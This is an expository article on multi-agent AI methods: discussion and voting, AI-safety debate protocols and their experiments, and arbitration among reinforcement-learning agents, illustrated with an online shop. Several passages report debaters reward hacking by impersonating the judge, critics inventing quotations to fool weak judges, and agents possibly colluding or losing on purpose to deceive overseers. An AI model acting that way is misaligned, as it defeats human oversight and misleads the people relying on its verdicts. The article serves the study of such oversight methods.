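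Discussion is most likely to lead agents from wrong answers to a right one when they can check an answer more easily than they can find it. Du and colleagues give an example in which a computer is downloading a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a minute and restarts 40% of the way through. After a 20-minute delay, the download has to begin again from the start. ChatGPT first answered that this would take 120 minutes, and Bard, a Google model, answered 100. Given Bard's working, ChatGPT counted the second download in full and corrected its answer to 160 minutes. A vote could not have produced that answer, because neither model had given it at first.

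Wynn and colleagues' groups gained from discussion most often on the GSM8K benchmark, perhaps because an agent can recalculate a step in a word problem but has less to check when two agents disagree about which everyday phrase fits best. Voting also works well on word problems, though. In Choi and colleagues' GSM8K tests, some discussion layouts beat a single Qwen agent, but an immediate vote did better than every layout.

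Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary debate helped a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Debate among four agents averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote of 20 samples. Most of the gain came from one set of 60 questions on a moral subject, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The average gain on the other seven sets was only 0.8 points. An older 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve after discussion. This is consistent with the idea that agents must be good enough at judging arguments for discussion to help, but two models are too few to establish it.

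Discussion is promising for detecting errors when the agents have to show their evidence. Chen and colleagues told agents to supply missing evidence, look for flaws in their own claims and accept correct points from the other agent, rather than aim for consensus. The software also checked that quotations matched the source exactly, and a judge model read the exchange and gave the verdict. Averaged over six pairs of models, this was the only discussion method they compared that beat the stronger model working alone. It resembles the rule Qiu and Gill tested for code review, which required a critic to cite code that contradicted the reviewer.

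Discussion may also suit writing tasks, where each agent produces a different text and there are no matching answers to count. Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists, and discussion raised the score from 66.0 to 73.8. The agents tended to drop facts on which they disagreed. Dropping them is useful if a false statement is worse than a missing one, but the scoring favoured it by leaving out any fact on which the biography gave no clear evidence. When Choi and colleagues tried discussion on 30 news summaries, the scores barely changed.

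The shop's three-to-two split is a good case for discussion because the objectors can name the line of code that charges the stored price, and the other agents can open the file and check. If the agents were predicting whether customers would notice a ten-minute delay in price changes, they would have little to check, and a vote on their separate predictions would probably be better. The shop could also skip discussion when all five agents agree, because Du and colleagues found it very difficult to change an agent's answer when many runs of its model had given the same one.

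## Setting two agents to argue before a judge

When agents share a goal, an agent that has found a real fault may drop its objection because the others disagree. Adversarial debate rewards it for persisting. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents see the same question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from conceding a point it could win.

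Irving and colleagues wanted to train agents on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Training over many debates makes an agent more likely to give answers that survive attack, and the agent can then answer new questions without an opponent. The shop would instead use debate to reach a verdict on one code change. Most experiments have also tested debate as a way to reach verdicts rather than to train agents.

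### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Suppose the judge is an engineer who has no time to read the whole change. The agent arguing for release says that no customer will pay an old price. Its opponent replies that checkout charges the price held in memory. The first agent says that checkout looks up the current price before charging. The opponent answers that this happens only when the price in memory is more than ten minutes old, and cites the line of code with that condition. The engineer can settle the dispute by reading that line.

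Each statement answers the one before it, so the debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the decision. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because that would admit Alaska was not the best answer. The judge should not stop as soon as the answer seems clear, because Alaska looks right after the passport objection to a judge who doesn't know about the express service.

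The same approach can settle questions about quantities. Suppose four of the shop's last 1,024 orders went through at an old price, but one agent claims that only three did. Its opponent asks how many were in each half of the list. The two counts must add up to three, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the first agent splits that half and gives a count for each part. After ten splits, a single order remains, and the engineer compares it with the price list. With a billion orders, the debate would need only 30 splits. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large number.

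Narrowing the dispute to the order record or the line of code helps only if the engineer can trust that evidence. The agents must not be able to forge the record or misquote the code.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is plausible when the opponent can defeat a false answer by exposing one flaw, because the liar then has to defend every part of the argument. They say that whether the assumption holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

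They also use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, to show how much debate could add to a judge's abilities. Suppose the judge can carry out only quick checks, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can answer only easy questions. If one agent supplies a solution, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. If a second agent may then attack the solution, the first wins when

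there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts x.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can also grow as a power of the question's length, the judge can decide any problem in the class PSPACE when both agents play perfectly. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game such as Go when the number of turns is limited. A beginner who cannot identify the best opening move can still count the score after two perfect players have finished.

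This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible argument. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction about real systems. In their much simpler experiment, two agents revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only a few of them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents chose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them.

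### Arguments too large to check

Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) had people debate physics questions before human judges, and changed the rules to counter tricks such as evasiveness and ambiguity. But because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one could still build a long argument in which both sides knew there was a mistake but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

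RSA-2048 illustrates the problem. Mathematicians know that this very large number is the product of smaller primes, but nobody has found them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors, picks some value X, and argues that none lie below X and none lie above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the debate moves to one of the two ranges, the dishonest debater can split that range again, and the honest debater faces the same problem.

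The honest debater can prove its own answer with a test that detects non-prime numbers without finding their factors. But its opponent can say that this proof must also contain a mistake. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other says is flawed but cannot locate the flaw in. Checking a few steps does not help much, because if one step in 1,000 is false, the judge would have to check 500 to have an even chance of finding it.

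Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than following the proof. They worried more about the arguments from their physics debates, because they could find no feature that separated the dishonest ones from the honest ones. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. This is a serious limit, because experts often have good reason to believe things they cannot prove to a layperson step by step.

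The shop would rarely face the problem when an agent can point to the faulty line, but it could when a 50,000-line change fails a test for reasons nobody can trace.

### Prover-estimator debate

One reply is to stop narrowing the dispute. Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large code change, they would have to explain every part in advance.

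Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the way debate narrows a dispute to a small claim. A prover answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims. An estimator gives a probability that each claim is true, but never has to say where the mistake is. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. That claim becomes the new topic, and the prover divides it in turn. At the end, a person judges one small claim directly.

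In the final round, the prover's reward is

direction × (truth − estimate)

The direction is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right. The truth is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use the same formula but test whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one.

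Suppose the shop's change has ten large modules, and the prover claims that all ten are free of faults. Both agents know from a failed test that exactly one is faulty, but neither can tell which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to guess the faulty module, and would be wrong nine times out of ten. In the new protocol, the estimator can say that the overall claim is false and that each module has a 90% chance of being sound. If the prover picks a module and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the prover can't expect to gain from either challenge unless it knows which module is faulty.

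An honest prover can still win. If the estimator denies a true answer, it must eventually contradict itself or give a wrong probability for a claim the person can check. The rewards grow each round, so the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the honest prover can answer every claim that might come up and that its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right has a ρ of 10, because the ten small risks can add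 up.

Stability matters because the estimator can defeat a fragile argument by doubting every part of it slightly. When an honest prover has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. (Their original proof contained an error in how it defined stability. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

Even with a stable argument, the guarantee can be weak. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument divides. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's advantage below this. The proof's upper limit on the computation needed to do so grows with the square of ρ^(d+1), which is about 17 million in this example. The limit also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each division, so ten claims give a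 further factor of about a billion. A trained model might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that deep arguments are practical.

Barnes doubts that the protocol solves the original problem. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she wrote that it did not handle the examples from 2020. In her view, the difficulty was always getting the judge to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid deception simply by rejecting both. Irving agreed that the new work should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. He added that the two agents need similar abilities, because a stronger prover could hide flaws that the estimator would miss. He also said that systematic bias in the human judge remains a big issue.

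An early attempt to train agents with this protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used a one-billion-parameter model for both roles and had it answer questions about long passages. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that small scale does not fully explain the failure. But they trained only one very small model, and its estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so their result is weak evidence of what a capable model would do.

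### When the judge lacks the evidence

Experiments with ordinary adversarial debate have had mixed results, which depend heavily on what the judge can see. Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. In some versions the debaters can read and quote the passage but the judge cannot. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one agent argues for one answer without an opponent.

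In a 2022 study, short debates between people did not help judges. In 2023, Michael and others hid the passage from the judge and found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and others reported in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that more persuasive debaters improved the results. Later that year, Kenton and others tested mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge had all the information. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

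*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes from this history that some of the gains came from retrieving evidence, not from better checking. If the shop's engineer cannot open the checkout code, two agents competing to quote it will probably help, but giving the engineer the file might help as much. Debate adds something more only if the engineer can read the file and would still miss the fault without the agents' arguments.

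A recent study with human judges falls between these cases. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters knew more about the subject than the judges, so they could help by supplying facts even though they had no hidden document.

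Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be noise. Random guessing would score 50%. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain why the debate group began below chance. Barnes has argued that debate experiments should test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, not whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The debates corrected some misconceptions, but 57.6% accuracy is far from that standard.

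Carro and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions that the debate had not covered. They say the benefit carried over to these questions, but their own test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of that. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote produced a stronger result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Reading debates had mixed effects on language models acting as judges. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar models that discussed the debate afterwards, outnumbered judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave in more often when they were wrong.

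### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues removed the information gap by giving the judge both the problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic built on the same model said whether it was correct and why. A weaker model then gave the verdict. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on wrong ones.

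The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself, first without a critic and then with one.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: without / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
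| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, mostly because the baseline improved. The changes for the last two pairs could have been due to chance.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's claims without verifying them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially since the pairs that gained were also the most capable. Still, the pattern suggests comparing the critic with the unaided judge on cases with known answers before adopting debate,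 because a judge has little to learn from a critic that does no better than it does.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals did not measurably change the score. In the pairs that gained, the judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant did not help as much as a critic on the programming problems, so the gain did not come just from using more computation.

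This experiment supports independent criticism more than adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody trained it to win. When debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the shop could have taken the critic's verdict and skipped the judge. A judge matters more when the critic is rewarded for objecting, because the critic's verdict is then weak evidence of what it found.

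### Training the debaters

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what happens when agents learn from such rewards. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, using it both as the agent that wrote each solution and as the agent that criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. It saw the same problem as the agents and had no answer key. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, for example, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

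Without a critic, the writer learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly steady for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

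Peak accuracy rose by only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This is the more useful result, because a developer who has no answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues could measure this effect because a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, but they do not know whether it would hold for questions of value or taste.

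The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the writer had misread the problem. Letting the writer reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore help when the agents have learned to mislead, although they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

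Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and others (2026) in which accuracy also improved but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They point out that Wells and others' model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and others limited the length of its reasoning. Separately, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This slow improvement is a problem for the idea that truth has a natural advantage in debate, at least when the judge is weak.

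### Could the two agents deceive the judge together?

Debate can work only if the agents really oppose each other. If both tell the shop's engineer that the change is safe, there is no dispute to narrow down, and the engineer cannot tell whether they are hiding a fault.

In 2022, the researcher Eric Drexler argued that developers can prevent this kind of collusion, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* presents a version of his argument. The argument concerns the conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested AI far more capable than people. Joint deception fails if any participant exposes it. Rewarding an agent for exposing the deception gives it a reason to do so, and the others have to rely on it not to. Coordination also becomes harder as the number of agents and the differences between them increase, and developers can control both. Drexler concludes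 that people could use very capable question-answering systems, even on problems of AI safety, without trusting any one of them.

Debate is a difficult case for Drexler's argument because it has only two agents, and they are often copies of one model. Copies are likely to reason the same way, so each may be able to predict that the other will stay silent. Using different models would make this less likely, but prover-estimator debate needs agents with similar abilities so that neither can hide a flaw from the other. A designer may not be able to satisfy both requirements fully. Drexler's argument could therefore hold for large and varied groups even if two extremely capable debaters would collude.

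Giving debaters opposed rewards may also fail to give them opposed goals. They cannot both win, but they might both want something outside the game. If both want the shop to release the change, the opponent can lose on purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore calls for an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. An agent that loses on purpose passes up such reward, so this evidence would count against collusion during training. The rules of debate do not provide the evidence, so it must be obtained separately.

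Some critics want a proof that no group of highly capable agents would collude, but one is unlikely because it is always possible to imagine agents that share a goal and trust one another. That possibility is a good reason not to treat opposed rewards as sufficient protection. It does not show that the particular agents a developer has trained would collude, so it is a poor reason to reject the approach altogether.

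Experiments by Kenton and colleagues offer some evidence that current models respond to opposed rewards. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, although it shared all its parameters with the writer and was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In another test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told the writer to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The writer soon ignored its instructions and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in normal debate, but the critic kept inventing flaws and the judge kept believing them. They call this a mild test, because a model that follows an instruction to mislead may be much easier to retrain than one that has learned to deceive for reasons of its own.

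## Giving agents different objectives and combining their preferences

In an adversarial debate, two agents have opposite goals so that a judge can read both sides. A designer may also give agents different goals when several things matter. The online shop needs fast pages, correct charges and low costs, and it could assign one agent to each. These agents will often disagree even when none is mistaken, so their disagreement is a poor sign of error. Their agreement is more useful, because if all three prefer the same option, nobody has to decide which goal matters most. But the agents still need to have their facts right, and agents built on the same model can share a factual mistake even if their goals differ.

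Most methods for combining such agents come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn the most. Training one agent to pursue every goal would require a single reward that covers them all, which is hard to write. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a simulated house robot that had to put out fires, pick up dirt, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and recharge. He mentions accidentally designing a reward under which the robot's best strategy was to jump in and out of its charging plug nonstop.

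Separate agents also have less to learn. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a five-by-five grid. An agent that tracks the rabbit, the food and the wolf faces 25³, or 15,625, possible situations. If one agent tracks the rabbit and the food while another tracks the rabbit and the wolf, each faces only 625.

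### What the agents report

Each agent can report its preferred action, a ranking of the actions, or a value for every action. In reinforcement learning this value is called a Q-value. It is the total reward the agent expects if it takes the action now and then carries on, with later rewards counting for less:

reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after that + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its size.

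Suppose the shop has three options for its code change, and its agents give them these values:

| Agent | A: release everywhere | B: release for product pages only | C: hold the change back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Safety (correct charges) | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Cost | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| **Sum** | **15** | **17** | **15** |

If the agents report only their first choices, the speed agent names A and the other two name C, so C wins an ordinary vote. No agent proposes B. Rankings would show that the speed and safety agents both put B second, but not that the speed agent loses 3 points if B is chosen and 8 if C is chosen. An arbiter needs the point values to see that B is a good compromise.

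### Adding up the values

The simplest arbiter adds up the agents' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total, which in the shop is B. Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied this design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where the values are Q-values that each agent learns from its own reward. They showed that the combined system earns the highest total reward if the agents learn by a rule called Sarsa, but can earn less if they learn by the better-known Q-learning.

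The two rules differ in what an agent assumes about the next step. After each action, the agent moves its estimate of that action's value towards one of these targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the agent's own favourite action at the next step

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the action that the system actually takes at the next step

Q-learning assumes that an agent will take the action it values most at the next step. This is reasonable when a single agent is in charge, but with several agents the arbiter may choose a different action, so each agent's value estimates are too optimistic.

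Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how this optimism can leave a system stuck. Suppose one agent earns 1 if the shop releases the change and another earns 1 if the shop scraps it. Either decision closes the case, but the arbiter can also wait a day. Releasing and scrapping each have a total value of 1. With Q-learning and a discount factor γ of 0.9, each agent values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes it will get its way tomorrow. The total for waiting is therefore 1.8, so the arbiter waits every day.

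Under Sarsa, the agents would learn that waiting leads only to more waiting. The value of waiting would fall towards zero, and the arbiter would release or scrap the change. Waiting would then be worth at most 0.9 in total, because only one agent can ever collect its reward.

This can happen even when the two options are not equally good. If scrapping earned only 0.6, waiting would still have a total value of 1.44, compared with 1 for releasing. Laroche and colleagues add that introducing randomness does not solve the problem, and that a system can keep moving between situations without ever completing a goal. They prove that a system cannot get stuck in this way if no agent ever rates an action as worse than losing a turn. Some scheduling tasks meet this condition, but navigation does not, since a step towards one goal may be a step away from another.

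Laroche and colleagues also compare two remedies. If the agents assume that all later actions will be random, the system avoids the trap and its learning settles, but it plans poorly for the long term. If they assume that the arbiter will follow its actual policy, as in Sarsa, their values satisfy the equation for the best overall policy. However, the arbiter's behaviour changes as the other agents learn, so there is no general guarantee that the values settle. When every agent sees the full situation, Sarsa agents together learn exactly as one Q-learning agent would from the combined reward. In a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, adding noise made the optimistic agents very unstable, while agents that learned from the arbiter's policy were robust to it.

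### Giving control to the agent with the most to lose

In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) proposed a different arbiter, in which each agent suggests an action with a weight W and the system carries out the suggestion with the highest weight. In his example, a robot collects food and takes it to a nest. The hiding agent always suggests going to the nest, with a weight of 9. The food agent's suggestion has a weight of 10 when the robot is carrying nothing and 5 when it is carrying food. Control therefore passes between the two agents, although neither knows that the other exists.

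Each agent learns its weight from experience. When the system overrules an agent, the agent compares the reward it had predicted for its own action with what actually happened, and moves its weight towards the difference. The weight therefore estimates how much the agent loses by being overruled. The winning agent doesn't update its weight. It loses nothing while it is in control, so updating would pull its weight towards zero until another agent took over, and the contest would never end. Humphrys only sketches a proof that the contest does end.

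If the agents can evaluate one another's actions, they can skip the learning and calculate their losses directly. Humphrys calls this negotiated W-learning. Suppose the shop's safety agent starts in control and suggests C. The speed agent would lose 10 − 2 = 8 and the cost agent would lose nothing, so the speed agent takes over with a weight of 8 and suggests A. The safety agent would now lose 7 and the cost agent 1. Neither exceeds 8, so the speed agent keeps control and the shop releases the change everywhere. The result is the same whichever agent starts.

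Humphrys describes the aim of W-learning as minimising the worst unhappiness, but the method doesn't achieve it in this example. The largest loss to any agent is 7 under A, 8 under C and only 3 under B, which W-learning cannot pick because no agent suggests it.

In his 1996 paper, Humphrys compared eight methods and tested six of them on the house robot. The table also includes a program he wrote by hand, which ignored people while there was a fire and ignored dirt while there was a fire or a person.

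| Method | How it chooses an action | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Learns the whole task from one reward | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program | Follows fixed priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, partial view | Highest learned loss, with each agent seeing only what its own goal requires | 13.4 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | A controller learns from the overall reward which agent to obey | 13.6 |
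| W-learning, full view | Highest learned loss, with agents seeing everything when they set their weights | 14.9 |
| Highest single value | Obeys the agent whose favourite action has the highest value | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | Highest calculated loss | 18.2 |
| Highest sum | Adds the agents' values | Not tested |
| Smallest total loss | Obeys the agent that costs the others least | Not tested |

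Humphrys concluded that selfish agents are justified. The experiment shows that splitting the goals worked much better than his single agent, which had to learn from over a million possible situations with a small neural network. It is weaker evidence that W-learning is better than the alternatives. The W-learning methods and the highest-value method had eight agents, and a search over many combinations tuned the size of each agent's rewards to raise the overall score. The hierarchical method had five agents and no such tuning. The experiment did not test the most natural alternative, which is to add the agents' values together.

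Humphrys expected adding the agents' values to work badly. He argued that with many agents, the majority would always prefer safe options, and an agent facing an unrecoverable loss might be unable to outweigh them. He also worried that the robot would dither between goals without finishing any. Choosing the action with the highest single value has the opposite fault, because one agent can override another that has more to lose. Suppose one agent values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. The highest-value rule picks the first action, which gives the agents a total of 1.1. W-learning picks the second action because the second agent has 0.9 to lose and the first only 0.1, and the total is 1.9. Adding the values would also pick the second action, so this example favours W-learning over the highest-value rule but not over a sum.

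### The problem of comparing scales

Every calculation so far has assumed that one point of speed is worth one point of safety, but the agents' learning doesn't guarantee this. If the designer halves all of the speed agent's rewards, the agent will behave exactly as before when left alone, but its values in the shop become 5, 3.5 and 1. The totals are now 10 for A, 13.5 for B and 14 for C, so C has the highest total. W-learning also picks C, because the speed agent now has only 4 to lose and the safety agent has 7. A vote of first choices still picks C, since the speed agent's favourite hasn't changed.

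More generally, if the designer multiplies the speed agent's values by s, C has the highest sum when s is below 0.6, B when s is between 0.6 and about 1.67, and A when s is higher. The designer could therefore get any of the three results by choosing s, without changing any agent's preferences.

The effect also appears in trained systems. Simpkins and Isbell trained their rabbit using a Sarsa system that added the values of two agents, one for finding food and one for avoiding the wolf. When they multiplied the wolf agent's rewards by ten, the trained system scored lower overall. A programmer who reuses someone else's agent could easily introduce the same mismatch in scale. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, starts from the same problem, that separately written agents may have incomparable reward scales.

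One remedy is to rescale the values so that each agent's worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the shop's original table, this gives totals of 1.50 for A, 1.48 for B and 2.00 for C. C now wins, mainly because of the cost agent. Its values originally ranged only from 4 to 6, but rescaling makes its mild preference count as much as the safety agent's strong one. Dividing each agent's values by their standard deviation also makes C win, for the same reason. Rescaling is fair if the original units were arbitrary, but it is a mistake if the cost agent's narrow range meant that the options cost nearly the same.

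Humphrys's search shows that the best reward scale can also depend on the arbitration rule. The agent that put out fires had a reward of 0.34 in the best set of agents for negotiated W-learning, but 1.00 in the best set for the highest-value rule. The designer therefore cannot choose the reward scales once and reuse them with every rule.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Votes and rankings avoid the problem of scale, but majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the safety agent swaps its values for B and C, so that it prefers B, then C, then A. The speed agent prefers A, then B, then C, and the cost agent prefers C, then A, then B. Two of the three agents now prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the arbiter picks, a majority prefers another.

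In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings can avoid every such difficulty. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) applied his result to agents that share control of one system. As Simpkins and Isbell describe it, a designer would like the arbiter to meet five conditions:

- It works for any possible set of agents.
- If every agent prefers one action, the arbiter picks it.
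- The choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one agent's values by a constant does not change the result.
- No agent gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no arbiter can meet all five conditions. Adding the values fails the fourth. Rescaling each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 meets the fourth but fails the third. For example, suppose an engineer adds option D, holding the change back and rewriting the whole checkout. The speed and safety agents give D the same values as C (2 and 7), and the cost agent gives it 0. D is no better than C for any agent and much worse for one, so nobody would choose it. But it widens the cost agent's range from 2 points to 6, which shrinks the gaps between its rescaled values for the other options. The rescaled totals become 1.83 for A, 2.15 for B, 2.00 for C and 1.00 for D, so the winner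 changes from C to B.

The theorem leaves a designer with plenty of choices. It doesn't apply when there are only two actions, so a majority vote between approving and rejecting a change can meet all five conditions. The first condition requires the arbiter to work for every imaginable set of agents, so the theorem doesn't rule out an arbiter that works well for the agents a designer has. For instance, if the options run from cautious to bold, and every agent likes an option less the further it is from its favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The fourth condition is undesirable if the designer can justify the exchange rate between speed and safety, because doubling the speed agent's values should change the result if speed matters twice as much.

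Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up the last condition instead and letting a "benevolent dictator", a special agent with its own objective, decide between the others. Simpkins and Isbell built an arbiter of this kind that learns which agent to follow in each situation. Its reward was 0 when the wolf caught the rabbit, 1 when the rabbit found food, and 0.5 for each other step that the rabbit survived. Multiplying the wolf agent's rewards by ten no longer lowered the score, because the arbiter never used the agents' values.

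In that experiment, Simpkins and Isbell scored both systems by the arbiter's reward, so the arbiter trained directly on the test measure while the summing system did not. This matters little for their main point, which is how each system responded to the change of scale. A more serious problem is that somebody still has to write the arbiter's reward and so decide how many meals are worth the risk of being eaten, though the design does put that decision in one visible place. The arbiter can also only choose which agent to follow, so in the shop it could not pick B.

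### Vetoes

Adding values lets a large enough gain on one goal make up for any loss on another. If the speed agent's values were twice as high, A would have the highest total, even though the safety agent gives it 0. If the shop decides that no gain in speed justifies a high risk of wrong charges, it can give the safety agent a veto, which removes any option that the agent values below a set limit before the arbiter compares the rest.

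With a limit of 5, the veto removes A from the original table. The sum still picks B and the vote still picks C. W-learning switches from A to B because B is now the speed agent's favourite. That agent would lose 5 under C, while the safety agent would lose 1 and the cost agent 2 under B.

| Rule | Original values | Speed values halved | Original values with safety veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | B | C | B |
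| Vote of first choices | C | C | C |
| W-learning | A | C | B |

No change to the speed agent's units can bring A back, but the limit's effect depends on the safety agent's units. If the safety agent's values were halved to 0, 3 and 3.5, a limit of 5 would remove every option. A limit on a measurable outcome, such as one wrong charge in 100,000 orders, would avoid this.

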